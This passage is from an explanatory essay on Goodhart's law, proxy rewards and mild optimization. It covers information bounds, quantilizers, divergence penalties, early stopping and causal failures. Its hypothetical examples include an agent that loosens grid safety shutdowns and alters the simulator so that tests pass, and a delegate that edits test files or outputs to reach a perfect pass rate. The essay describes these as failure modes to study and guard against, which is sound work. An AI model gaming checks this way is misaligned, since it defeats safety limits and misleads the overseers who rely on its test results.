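The objectives in this model score outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. The principal's true reward gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1. The principal writes a proxy reward from its preferences alone, before anyone knows which outcomes the environment will allow. The delegate then learns exactly how the environment works and chooses the policy, or complete plan of action, with the highest expected proxy reward.

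They compare the result with two baselines. Contemporary value is the best average result a policy can achieve when it is chosen without information about the environment or the goal. It roughly represents the world before anyone uses the AI. Primordial value is the best average result when a fully informed delegate maximizes a reward that contains no information about the goal. A catastrophe is any performance below a safety threshold that lies between these two values.

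Marklund and colleagues use a humanoid robot to explain how blind action could do better than expert optimization. If an untrained neural network controls the robot's joints, the robot will fall over and lie there. If a superintelligent robot instead maximizes the output of an untrained network, it will rearrange the world into whatever that network happens to score highest, and people would probably find the result disastrous.

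Suppose 90% of policies lead to safe outcomes, because most policies achieve very little, but only 1% of attainable outcomes are safe. An incompetent delegate in effect picks a policy at random, so it is safe 90% of the time. A competent delegate can pick its outcome, so unless the proxy contains some information about which outcomes are safe, the delegate will be safe only 1% of the time.

Their more practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If it does nothing, the grid runs as before, and if it acts at random, it will hardly ever write a change that engineers accept. A capable agent rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests might loosen the limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. Engineers could correct the reward after seeing this failure, but they could not list every such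 failure in advance.

### The information bound

Marklund and colleagues prove that a proxy that keeps average performance at or above the safety threshold must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

(1/a) × [v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))]

Here v is the safety threshold and b is a baseline equal to the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. Attainability, a, is the chance that a fully informed delegate could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The formula uses the outcome with the highest chance.

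With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, the part in brackets is about 2.33 bits, the information needed to raise the chance that an outcome is safe from 1% to 50%. If the attainability is one in a million, the delegate typically has to go through about a million outcomes before it finds one it can reach. The proxy therefore needs 2.33 bits for each of roughly a million outcomes, so the bound is about 2.33 million bits.

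This is about 290 kilobytes. A person who says which of two answers is better provides at most one bit, so supplying that much information would take at least 2.33 million comparisons. At ten seconds each, that is a little over three years of full-time work, which a large developer could easily afford. If the attainability is one in 10¹², the bound is about 290 gigabytes, or over three million years of such work. Human writing also contains a great deal of information about what people want, but the second bound is still far more daunting than the first.

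The result therefore depends mostly on attainability. Making outcomes a million times harder to attain multiplies the bound by a million, whereas lowering the baseline from 0.01 to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ multiplies it by only about 71. If the delegate could attain even one specific outcome in half of all environments, the bound would fall below five bits.

Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be enormous. In the grid example, an outcome is the full record of what the agent will observe, and specifying one might take terabytes. They suggest that the principal would need a plan covering millions or billions of outcomes. But for the formula to yield a terabyte per outcome at a threshold of 0.5, the baseline would have to be about one in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. The word "prohibitive" depends on these quantities, which are guesses about the world and do not come from the proof.

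### Outcomes that resemble each other

The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so you would learn nothing about one outcome from knowing that another is good, even if the two differed by a single line in a log file. Human preferences clearly don't work this way, and a proxy that can generalize needs much less information than the theorem implies.

Marklund and colleagues address this by grouping outcomes into independent cells, where every outcome in a cell has the same reward. The same bound applies, with the attainability of a whole cell replacing that of a single outcome. They argue that this need not make the bound much smaller. In an environment without chance, if all the outcomes in a cell are attainable together or not at all, the cell is no easier to reach than any one of its outcomes.

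The size of the bound depends mostly on that assumption. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each attainable with a probability of one in a million. If either all of them are attainable or none are, the cell's attainability is still one in a million, and the bound is still 2.33 million bits. If they are attainable independently, the chance of reaching at least one is 63%, and the bound is 3.7 bits. For a broad cell such as "the grid keeps running and nobody gets hurt", independence seems closer to the truth, because an agent that can't bring about one version of that outcome can usually bring about another. With a bound of 3.7 bits, the theorem no longer rules out that so little information would be enough, but it doesn't show that it would be.

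The theorem also assumes that the set of attainable outcomes gives no information about which ones are good. This is doubtful too, because people's needs developed in the world they live in. Breathable air, for example, is both common and valuable, so a delegate could learn something about human values by studying the world.

The bound still applies if the delegate corrects the proxy with Bayes' rule. Marklund and colleagues prove that performance never gets worse when the delegate replaces the proxy with its best estimate of the true reward given the proxy, but the same amount of information is still necessary. This delegate treats the proxy as evidence but overlooks other evidence. In the example with 90% and 1%, most policies are harmless, which is a good reason to choose an ordinary one. A delegate that evaluates only outcomes, and not the actions that produce them, ignores that reason.

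### Goldilocks' law

If better information is too difficult to get, the principal can instead limit how hard the delegate optimizes. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' law. However few bits the proxy may contain, some proxy beats the contemporary value when the delegate pursues it with some positive level of optimization pressure. They limit the pressure with a KL penalty that keeps the delegate's choice of policy close to a random choice among the best uninformed policies. The result requires only that some of these policies sometimes turn out better than others.

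In the proof, the proxy is a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus random noise. Weak optimization pressure makes the delegate slightly more likely to choose policies that score well on the proxy, and these policies have slightly higher true value on average. The initial gain is proportional to how much the policies differ in true value. Strong pressure would instead lead the delegate to outcomes that can't be judged from the little information the proxy contains.

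The gain can be very small. Suppose there are two such policies, one worth 0.4 and the other 0.6, and the principal can't tell which is which. Picking one at random is worth 0.5 on average. If the true reward has a weight of 0.1 in the proxy and the optimization pressure is also 0.1, the average rises to about 0.5001. The theorem proves that a useful level of pressure exists for some proxy, but it doesn't provide a way to find that level for the proxy a principal actually has.

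It is also unclear how far the theory applies to AI systems that developers train for a limited time and then deploy without further learning. These systems don't explicitly maximize a reward after deployment, though they may behave as if they did. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such systems would be safe.

### Learning preferences during operation

The bound applies to a proxy that the principal fixes before the delegate learns about the environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the delegate instead keep learning what people want while it works. The principal could comment on the delegate's actions, and the delegate could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn some preferences from the environment.

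The saving could be very large. In the earlier example, the principal has to provide information about roughly a million outcomes because it doesn't know which ones the delegate will be able to reach. Suppose the delegate first works out what is attainable, then describes attainable outcomes to the principal one at a time. If 1% of them are safe, the principal will have to judge about 100 on average to find a safe one. A hundred yes-or-no answers contain at most 100 bits, compared with a bound of 2.33 million bits.

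This works only if the delegate describes the outcomes accurately and the principal can recognize a safe one. Both become harder as the delegate grows more capable, since its plans may rely on things the principal doesn't understand. Marklund and colleagues do not prove that continual learning prevents catastrophe, and leave that question for further work.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested updating a proxy in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained a language model with 410 million parameters over four rounds. In each round they collected new judgments of the model's latest answers, retrained a small reward model on those judgments, and trained the language model on the reward model's scores. A reward model with seven billion parameters supplied the judgments in place of people and also served as the measure of true quality.

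Over-optimization tended to decrease from round to round. Retraining on the judgments from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives. But for most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four with every method. Restarting each round from the original language model was reliable, while models that carried over their earlier training often failed to recover from early mistakes.

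These results support frequent updating, but the conditions were favourable. The judge was about 17 times as large as the model it was judging, and its verdicts were correct by definition. A principal that delegates to something more capable than itself has neither advantage.

### Where omission fits among the four kinds

In Neth's example, the proxy measures x without error, nobody manipulates the measurement, and the delegate does not aim to reduce y. That rules out both adversarial failure and ordinary regressional failure, in which the principal mistakes luck for value.

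Omission can look like a regressional failure when the delegate only selects among existing options. If x and y vary independently across a set of candidate programs, the program with the highest x has an average expected y. The omitted feature then acts like random error, and the choice is still good on average. Serious harm begins when high values of x are possible only with low values of y.

This is closest to extremal failure. Demski and Garrabrant compare the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. In the table, true value rises one for one with x until x reaches 4, and a principal who extrapolated from this would be wrong about every higher value of x. The resource limit works like the edge of the disc in *Goodhart Taxonomy*. Unlike in a change of regime, though, more x is still better if y stays the same, but y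 can't stay the same as x rises once the limit is reached.

A delegate that acts on the world can also cause harm directly, by taking resources away from something its target omits. Neth notes that this may explain why correlations disappear under optimization. If people value only x, and y has usually been correlated with it, then maximizing y will drive x to its minimum whenever the two compete for resources.

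The information bound also has a regressional part. When a proxy contains little information about the true reward, the outcome with the highest score is barely better than a random one. This failure was mild when the options were programs of roughly similar quality, but it is catastrophic when the options are all the outcomes a superintelligent delegate could bring about, because nearly all of those are terrible.

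A proxy can include everything that matters and still fail because it gives a little credit to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies an agent that can reach a valuable final goal or stay at an intermediate stage that is useful only for reaching that goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns a reward of 100, but the agent can reach it only once every 100 steps, for an average of 1 per step. If the proxy also gives a reward of 5 for each step spent at the intermediate stage, the agent will stay there and never reach the goal.

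Reducing noise in a target doesn't add a feature that the target omits. Even if the company runs its tests more often, or has a second team write more of them, the delegate will still have no reason to protect customers' privacy.

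## Mild optimization as a remedy

A principal that can't write a complete target can still limit how hard the delegate pursues the one it has. Mild optimization is any method that deliberately stops short of maximizing the proxy. Goldilocks' law implies that some level of pressure on some proxy will help, but it doesn't identify that level. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, a design for which the principal can calculate a limit on the expected error.

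### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction f of a base distribution, ranked by the proxy. The base distribution is a trusted spread of ordinary actions, and the principal needs good reason to think that the proxy's average error over it is small. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Taylor's work, suggests weighting actions by how likely a person is to take them. The procedure has four steps:

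1. Someone supplies the base distribution, P.
2. The delegate ranks the actions by proxy score.
3. It discards all but the highest-ranked actions, keeping just enough to make up a fraction f of the probability in P.
4. It picks one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to P.

When f is 100%, the delegate imitates the base distribution. As f shrinks toward zero, the delegate approaches a maximizer limited to actions in the base distribution. The company could approximate a 1% quantilizer by having its staff write 1,000 programs and picking at random among the ten that pass the most tests.

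The guarantee follows from the last two steps. The surviving actions had a total probability of f in the base distribution, and their probabilities must now add up to 1, so each becomes 1/f times as likely as before. Discarded actions get a probability of zero, so no action becomes more than 1/f times as likely as it was.

Let e(a) be the amount by which the proxy overstates the value of action a, or zero if it doesn't overstate it, and let c be the average of e over the base distribution. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks a, then

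Σ Q(a) e(a) ≤ Σ (P(a)/f) e(a) = c/f.

Suppose c is 0.01, meaning the company's tests overstate the share of orders a program gets right by one percentage point on average. If the company keeps the top 10%, the average overstatement is at most 0.1. Keeping the top 1% raises that limit to 1, which is useless because a share can't be wrong by more than 1.

Both limits can be reached. If one base program in a hundred is a lookup table and the tests score all the others accurately, c is about 0.01. Lookup tables pass every test, so they make up a tenth of the top 10% and all of the top 1%. MIRI suggests choosing the highest acceptable error, r, and setting f = c/r. A company that can tolerate an average overstatement of 0.05 would keep the top 20%.

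The proof doesn't require anyone to know which actions the proxy overrates. It also doesn't depend on how the actions are ranked, so the limit holds even if the delegate ranks them dishonestly, as long as someone else supplies the base distribution and makes the random draw.

The next table covers the company's programs again. The spread of values and test errors is the same as before, and one program in every 10,000 is a lookup table.

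| Fraction kept | Chance of picking a lookup table | Average share of orders right |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01% | 85.0% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 87.4% |
| 1% | 1% | 87.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 80.8% |
| 0.01% | 100% | about 0% |

MIRI warns that lowering f seems to improve performance while adding risk, until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. A company that lowered f from 10% to 1% would see a small improvement and might reasonably try 0.1% next.

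### When imitation or maximization is safer

Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same protection gets a higher average proxy score. Suppose the principal requires that the expected cost be at most 1/f times its base level, whichever actions carry the cost. A strategy that made some action more than 1/f times as likely as in the base distribution would violate this if all the cost lay in that action, so 1/f is a cap for every action. The average score under this cap is highest when the best-scoring actions are as likely as the cap allows and the rest are dropped, which is what a quantilizer does.

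This result assumes that hidden errors only make an action worse than its score. Carey (2019) drops that assumption in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* He divides true performance into an explicit reward, which the agent can see, and an implicit reward, which it can't. The demonstrators' average implicit reward is at least −k, so they may leave something out of the instructions but mostly get it right in practice.

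If the implicit reward can be positive, gains on the discarded actions can hide losses on the ones the quantilizer keeps. With k = 0.01 and f = 10%, the guaranteed limit on the loss is 0.1 if the implicit reward is never positive and 0.19 if it can be as high as 0.01. If the implicit reward has no upper limit, quantilizing no longer offers the best guarantee, and the strategy that offers it depends on how bad the implicit reward can get.

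Suppose the explicit reward averages 5 over all the demonstrations and 7 over the top 10%, and its maximum is 9. Let k be 1. If the implicit reward can't fall below −3, a maximizer is guaranteed at least 9 − 3 = 6, an imitator 5 − 1 = 4, and a quantilizer 7 − 3 = 4, so the maximizer has the best guarantee. If the implicit reward can fall to −8, the guarantees become 1, 4 and −1, and the imitator has the best one. If the implicit reward has no upper or lower limit, only the imitator has a guarantee.

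In *When to use quantilization*, a companion essay, Carey argues that the last case is the most realistic one for a fully general, autonomous task, because ordinary actions can have enormous, unforeseen consequences. Human actions may be acceptable on average only because their good consequences offset the bad ones, and a quantilizer could keep the bad ones and lose the good ones. MIRI reports the same weakness from Taylor's paper. For narrower tasks, Carey thinks quantilization could work if a modest improvement on human performance is enough, if everything important is in either the explicit reward or the demonstrations, and if the system doesn't make large unseen benefits rarer. The top actions must also score far enough above average to justify departing from imitation.

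### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the agent received a flawed reward. In Mountain Car, a car in a valley was supposed to reach a finish line quickly, but the reward was the car's displacement to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot was supposed to keep moving forward, but the reward was how far it leaned forward. In Video Pinball, the reward was the game's score, which a player can run up by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The true reward subtracted a penalty for doing this.

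People supplied 901 demonstrations for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball. For each task, Carey trained imitators on all the demonstrations and quantilizers on only the top-scoring ones, ranging from the top 50% to the top 1%. He also trained agents to maximize the flawed reward.

In all three tasks, the maximizing agents exploited the flaw and did badly on the true reward, and the quantilizers beat them. In Hopper, quantilizers that kept the top 1% did substantially better than plain imitation, while larger fractions gave little improvement. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperformed the baselines, but the only baseline it beat in all three tasks was the one that maximized the reward.

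The theoretical guarantee applied only to Video Pinball, because the penalty there could only lower the score, yet quantilization did best in Hopper. Carey points out that the quantilizers had only samples from the base distribution and only approximated the policy the theorem describes. Discarding 99% of 380 demonstrations also leaves about four to learn from. The experiments are good evidence that staying near human behaviour prevents the exploits, but weak evidence that quantilizing improves much on imitation.

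### Capping the ratio or the average

A quantilizer limits how much more likely each action can become. A KL penalty limits only the average logarithm of that increase, so it can fail when rewards are heavy-tailed.

In the earlier power-law example, a model with a KL divergence of only about 0.15 made extreme answers ten million times as common. A quantilizer that keeps the top 1% has a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6, roughly thirty times as large, but it can make those answers at most a hundred times as common. They would then add about 0.00015 to the average reward instead of 15. A small KL divergence is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe from rare errors.

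The cap holds for heavy-tailed errors as long as their average is finite. Under the same power law, the errors average 1.5 over all answers. Even if the proxy consisted entirely of error, the top 1% of answers would have an average error of about 7, far below the quantilizer's limit of 150.

The limit on error doesn't guarantee a good choice, though. With the power-law errors in the earlier table, keeping the top 1% gave worse results than keeping the top half. The principal also needs to know c, which is hard to estimate when errors are rare and large. An error of a million units that occurs once in a million actions adds 1 to c, but a sample of 1,000 actions will miss it 99.9% of the time.

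Best-of-N selection also caps how much more likely any answer can become. In Gui and colleagues' formula, an answer that scores higher than a fraction u of all answers becomes N × u^(N−1) times as likely as under the base distribution, which is never more than N. Best-of-100 therefore has the same cap as a 1% quantilizer. Its average proxy score is slightly lower, as Taylor's optimality result implies. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 100 averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and a random choice from the top 1% averages 2.67. A delegate that takes the best of a million answers has a cap of a million, so the cap gives no protection against anything that occurs once in a million draws.

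*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) gives an example of a filter that rejects most unsafe answers but lets a few through. Of the accepted answers, 97.5% are safe, with a true reward of 0.8, and 2.5% are unsafe, with a true reward of 0.2. The learned reward is the true reward plus a normally distributed error, whose standard deviation is 0.2 for safe answers and 1 for unsafe ones. As N grows, best-of-N increasingly picks unsafe answers. A quantilizer that keeps the top fraction f of the accepted answers would pick an unsafe one about 5% of the time if f were 10%, about a third of the time if f were 1%, and almost always if f were 0.1%. Quantilizing with a very small f is therefore little safer than maximizing.

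Carey warns about another common compromise, an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of reward and similarity to the demonstrations. If the agent has a continuous range of actions and always picks the single best one, that action becomes infinitely more likely than in the base distribution, so the hidden loss has no upper limit.

### Penalizing the average ratio

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replace the quantilizer's hard cap with a penalty that trained agents can optimize. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and require only that the proxy and true reward have a positive correlation, r, over the situations this policy encounters. They define reward hacking as optimizing the proxy in a way that yields less true reward than the base policy.

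Their penalty uses the chi-squared divergence, χ², which averages the likelihood ratio itself, minus 1, where KL divergence averages its logarithm. The model that makes extreme answers ten million times likelier has a χ² of about 100,000, compared with 99 for a quantilizer that keeps the top 1%. If we measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

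For a quantilizer that keeps the top fraction f, χ² is 1/f − 1. Suppose the proxy is normally distributed and its correlation with the true reward, r, is 0.8. Keeping the top 20% raises the proxy by 1.4 standard deviations, and the theorem's square-root term is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the true reward must rise by at least 0.25 standard deviations. Keeping the top 10% raises the proxy by about 1.75, but the square-root term is 1.8, so the theorem no longer guarantees an improvement. For the top 1%, a guarantee would require a correlation above about 0.96. These are worst-case bounds. If the proxy and true reward were jointly normal, keeping the top 20% would raise the true reward by 1.12 standard deviations.

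The theorem requires finite variances, because the correlation is otherwise undefined. The quantilizer's bound requires only a finite average error, so it also holds for some heavy-tailed errors with infinite variance.

Laidlaw and colleagues also penalize divergence from the base policy in the occupancy measure, which is how often the agent reaches each state and takes each action there. The usual KL penalty instead compares the agent's choice of action in each situation with the base policy's. Small changes in each choice can add up until the agent spends its time in quite different situations. For example, an agent controlling a diabetic patient's insulin can give slightly less each time and leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on the choices alone can guarantee a minimum true reward.

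They tested this in three of the environments Pan and colleagues used, in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes, and on a language model. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on choices | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
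| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | none |

For a language model that gives a single answer, the two ways of measuring divergence coincide. The χ² penalty beat KL there by less than the spread among the KL runs, so the result is suggestive at best. The evidence is much stronger in the glucose task, where the penalty on occupancy closed about 86% of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward, while the usual penalty closed none of it. In the pandemic task, a KL penalty on states alone did best, but it closed only about a fifth of the gap.

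The figures show each penalty at its best strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues could identify because they had the true reward. A principal without it would have to set the strength using the formula, which requires a good estimate of the correlation r. The researchers also had to train a second network to estimate the occupancy divergence, and the theorem doesn't cover errors in that estimate.

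### Stopping early

A principal can also let the delegate maximize the proxy as usual but stop it partway. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for when to stop. The rule requires no base distribution of trusted actions, but the principal needs an upper limit on the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward.

"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" represents each policy as a point whose coordinates give how often the agent takes each action in each state. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in that space. Training first moves the policy in the proxy's direction. When the policy reaches a face, it slides along it, gaining less proxy reward for each unit of distance. If the direction of the slide is more than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction, the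 true reward falls.

Let θ be the largest possible angle between the two rewards, and φ the angle between the proxy and the current path. In the worst case, the path makes an angle of φ + θ with the true reward, which starts to fall once this sum exceeds 90°. Training should therefore stop when the proxy's rate of gain, as a share of its maximum, drops below sin θ. If θ is 30°, the limit is one half, so an agent whose rate drops from 1 to 0.8, 0.6 and then 0.4 should stop before the stretch at 0.4.

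Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random environments with up to 512 states. It prevented every decline in true reward. But it reduced the attainable reward by an average of 10% to 44%, depending on the environment, because it stops optimization as soon as any reward function within the angle would fall. Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in only 19.3% of the experiments, so the rule often reduced reward to prevent a decline that would not have happened. The researchers recommend it mainly where avoiding such declines is essential.

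Overestimating θ only wastes reward, but underestimating it can leave the principal with as much damage as ordinary optimization. In large environments, the principal would also have to estimate the frequencies of states and actions from a limited number of runs.

Some training is mild without anyone intending it. The *AISC team report* shows that stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, hovers around the minimum error rather than settling exactly there if its steps stay the same size. It usually hovers farther out when the steps are larger. But developers normally shrink the steps as training goes on, which reduces this effect, and a model that stays near an optimum of the proxy may still be far from trusted behaviour.

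### What mild optimization protects against

Quantilizers are best suited to extremal failure. In the disc example, a random choice from the top 1% has an average goal value of about 2.1. That is lower than the 2.7 from a search of 10,000 options, but higher than the 0 from an unlimited search.

They can also help with features that the target omits, because imitation supplies some of the information about the goal that is missing from the proxy. The tests don't check whether a program exposes customers' records, but the company's staff rarely write programs that do, so few programs in the base distribution expose them. Such programs can become at most 1/f times as common.

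Whether mild optimization helps with regressional failure depends on how the errors are distributed. If they have heavy tails, choosing at random from a generous top fraction of options can prevent most of the loss. If value and error are both normal with variance 1, mild optimization only reduces performance. The best-scoring of a million options then has an average value of 3.44, compared with 1.88 for a random choice from the top 1%.

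A quantilizer protects against causal and adversarial failures only when the bad actions are rare in the base distribution. If staff doctor the test files once in 100,000 attempts, a 1% quantilizer will do so at most once in 1,000. If they do it once in 50 attempts, doctored tests could fill the whole top 1%. The same limit applies to programs that behave well only under test. A delegate that supplies the base distribution can make such programs arbitrarily common.

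### A trusted source of superhuman actions

The limit c/f doesn't depend on the delegate's intelligence, so a stronger delegate can't exceed it by ranking the same actions more cleverly. In return, the principal gives up much of the benefit of a stronger delegate, because a quantilizer can't choose an action that the base distribution lacks, and can reliably choose a rare one only if f is tiny.

If the company wants to be sure of getting a program so good that its staff would write one only once in a billion attempts, it must set f to one in a billion or less. The average error can then grow a billionfold, so keeping it below 0.1 would require a c below 10⁻¹⁰. If each failure is an error of 1, the company would have to check about 30 billion ordinary programs without finding a failure to be 95% confident that c is that low.

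Choosing among random draws gains little even with a perfect proxy. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which studies pessimistic selection as a remedy for reward hacking in best-of-N, includes a proof that when values are normally distributed, no way of choosing among N draws can average more than √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. For a million draws this limit is about 5.3, which in the company's case would mean roughly 95.5% of orders right instead of 85%. *AISC team report* adds that when options vary in many dimensions, nearly all of the top fraction may lie close to the cutoff, so a quantilizer would usually pick something that only just qualifies. The team doesn't know whether real sets of actions have this geometry.

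The principal could get a more capable base distribution from another AI system, but then it would need a reason to trust that system. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) offers a partial answer for a principal that has several models and thinks some of them are safe, without knowing which. The method weights each output by the sum of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it. Suppose there are three models and s is 2. If one model produces a harmful output half the time and the other two produce it once in a million times, the output's weight is two in a million. As long as two of the models are safe, an output's weight can't exceed the sum of the probabilities those two assign to it. When the models agree too little, the method may return no answer.

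This moves trust from one model to a group, and the guarantee is only as good as the group's safest s members. The three models may share the same faults if developers trained them on similar data. MIRI lists three unanswered questions about quantilizers: where the trusted distribution comes from, how to estimate c, and how much risk to accept. LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

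### A maximizer with a short message

One argument against quantilizers is that they are roughly equivalent to maximizers limited to strategies with short descriptions. Suppose every strategy is a string of bits, the base distribution picks bits at random, and strings can contain programs that generate longer plans. Then any strategy that takes n bits to describe has a probability of about 1/2ⁿ. A quantilizer with f = 1/2ⁿ will therefore do about as well as the best n-bit strategy, or better.

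Conversely, suppose a simple program generates a fixed, pseudo-random list of strategies. One in 2ⁿ of them falls in the top 1/2ⁿ, so one will probably appear within the first few multiples of 2ⁿ entries. A maximizer can identify it by its position, which takes about n bits plus a constant for the program. By this reckoning, a quantilizer that keeps the top one in a million resembles a superintelligence that can send a message of about 20 bits. If a message that short can start something dangerous, quantilizing won't prevent it.

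The equivalence is loose, because the constant may be larger than n. It also depends on the base distribution. When P comes from human behaviour, the actions people often take have short descriptions, and a dangerous strategy that nobody would try needs a very long one. The argument does establish that log₂(1/f) is the optimization power, in bits, that the principal allows relative to the base distribution. Keeping the top 1% allows 6.6 bits. Quantilizing over random programs is dangerous even with few bits, because random programs are not a trusted distribution.

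### Many small choices

The guarantee weakens quickly when a delegate makes many decisions. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a delegate makes 20 choices, each time picking at random from the top half of its options. Each action becomes at most twice as likely, but a sequence of 20 actions can become 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely.

If the harms from each choice simply add up, the total expected harm still only doubles. But some harms depend on the combination of choices. Suppose each choice is between two equally common settings for a machine, and one sequence of 20 settings disables its safety system. Random choices would produce that sequence about once in a million times. A delegate that quantilizes each choice separately could produce it every time if the proxy slightly favours the setting in that sequence at each step.

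The principal can avoid this by applying the cap to the whole sequence. With f at 50% for all 20 choices together, the dangerous sequence becomes at most twice as likely, but the delegate can exert only one bit of optimization in total. On a long project, that would leave it almost no room to improve on the base distribution. Laidlaw and colleagues address a related problem by preferring occupancy measures, which account for where many small changes lead.

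### Successors

A capable quantilizer may build another agent to do the work, and its guarantee doesn't require the new agent to quantilize. MIRI says quantilization "doesn't seem likely to tile", meaning that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve the method when it improves itself or builds a successor. If maximizing would raise the proxy further, building a maximizer will rank near the top of the quantilizer's options.

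Taylor's partial answer relies on the base distribution. An agent that only needs a satisfactory score may well build a maximizer, because that is an effective way to reach the score. A quantilizer will rarely do so if MIRI's condition holds and the base distribution gives a very low probability to handing the task to a maximizer. A 1% quantilizer can make an action at most 100 times as likely as it is in the base distribution, so if people would build a maximizer one time in a million, the quantilizer will do so at most once in 10,000. But if engineers routinely hand such tasks to powerful optimizing programs, the action is already likely, and this cap hardly restrains the quantilizer.

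Successors that do quantilize can still weaken the limit. Suppose each new agent takes its predecessor's behaviour as its base distribution and keeps the top 10%. After three generations, an action can be 1,000 times as likely as it was in the original distribution, and an average error of 0.01 can grow to 10. To keep the original limit, every successor would have to measure its departure from the original distribution, even if it considers that distribution a poor guide.

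## Causal Goodhart: raising the measure without the goal

Mild optimization limits how hard a delegate searches for a high score. But a delegate with write access to the test files hardly needs to search, because one edit can take the pass rate to 100%. This is a causal failure because the edit bypasses whatever connects the measure to the goal.

### Finding a high score and making one

MIRI gives the example of trying to make it rain by carrying an umbrella. Suppose it rains on 30% of all days, but on 80% of the days when most people carry umbrellas. A gardener who picks one of those days will see rain 80% of the time, but one who hands out umbrellas on a random morning will still see rain only 30% of the time.

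Statisticians write do(M = m) when someone forces M to the value m, as opposed to finding it there. Forcing M cuts it off from its usual causes, so its value no longer carries any information about them. Take the earlier example in which goal and error are independent, each with variance 1. An option that turns out to score 4 is worth 2 on average, but an average option whose score someone has set to 4 is still worth 0:

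E[G | M = 4] = 2

E[G | do(M = 4)] = 0

In the same example, a delegate has to search about a million options to find one that scores 6.88, and that option is worth 3.44. A delegate that can set the score gets 6.88 from the first option it tries, and that option is worth nothing on average. A causal failure can therefore be complete after one action, whereas extremal failures and heavy tails mostly threaten a principal whose delegate searches widely.

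Causal Goodhart can happen without a mistake about the facts. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. The model may be accurate beforehand, but enough windmills in one area will slow the wind there, and the old relationship will no longer hold.

### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant draw causal failures as diagrams, with arrows from causes to effects, and sort them by which variable someone forces.

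In one diagram, a shared cause affects both the goal and the measure. An example is a pair of tests on which students' scores are correlated. If a teacher teaches every student general test-taking skills, a student's score on one test will probably be a weaker predictor of their score on the other, because the remaining differences between students come from things other than those skills.

This could happen to the company through a software library that reads dates and currencies. Suppose differences in library quality shift a program's pass rate and the share of real orders it gets right by the same amount, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. Each figure also varies independently for other reasons, with a standard deviation of one point. The correlation between pass rate and real accuracy is then 0.8, and the best-scoring of 100 programs gets about 4.5 points more real orders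 right than average. Now the delegate puts the same excellent library into every program, which raises both figures by four points. Library quality no longer varies, so the correlation among the new programs is zero. The best-scoring of 100 still passes 2.5 points more tests than the average program, but it is no better at real orders. Adding the library was still an improvement, and the company goes wrong only if it keeps choosing programs by their pass rate.

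In a second diagram, the goal affects the measure through an intermediary. For example, a program that handles orders correctly writes correct results to an output file, and the test runner compares that file with the expected answers. A delegate that writes the file directly can make every test pass without changing the program's accuracy, so the pass rate no longer depends on accuracy. An auditor who checked only the expected answers and the comparison script would find no changes to either.

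Finally, the delegate can set the measure itself, for instance by editing the summary to read 100% or by replacing the expected answers. Either way, it changes a cause of the score that the company had assumed would stay fixed. Manheim and Garrabrant give the same structure for the cobra effect, where people breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

A wrong diagram produces a causal failure only if somebody acts on it. If the company overlooks a shared cause or an intermediary but only chooses among finished programs, the oversight leads to regressional or extremal failure instead.

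### When editing becomes cheaper than fixing

A delegate that treats the proxy as a target will take the route to a high score that requires the least effort. Suppose a program passes 90% of the tests and gets 85% of real orders right. It has ten bugs, and fixing each one adds a point to the pass rate and 0.8 points to accuracy on real orders. The delegate is willing to spend up to 11 hours of computing time to raise the pass rate by a point.

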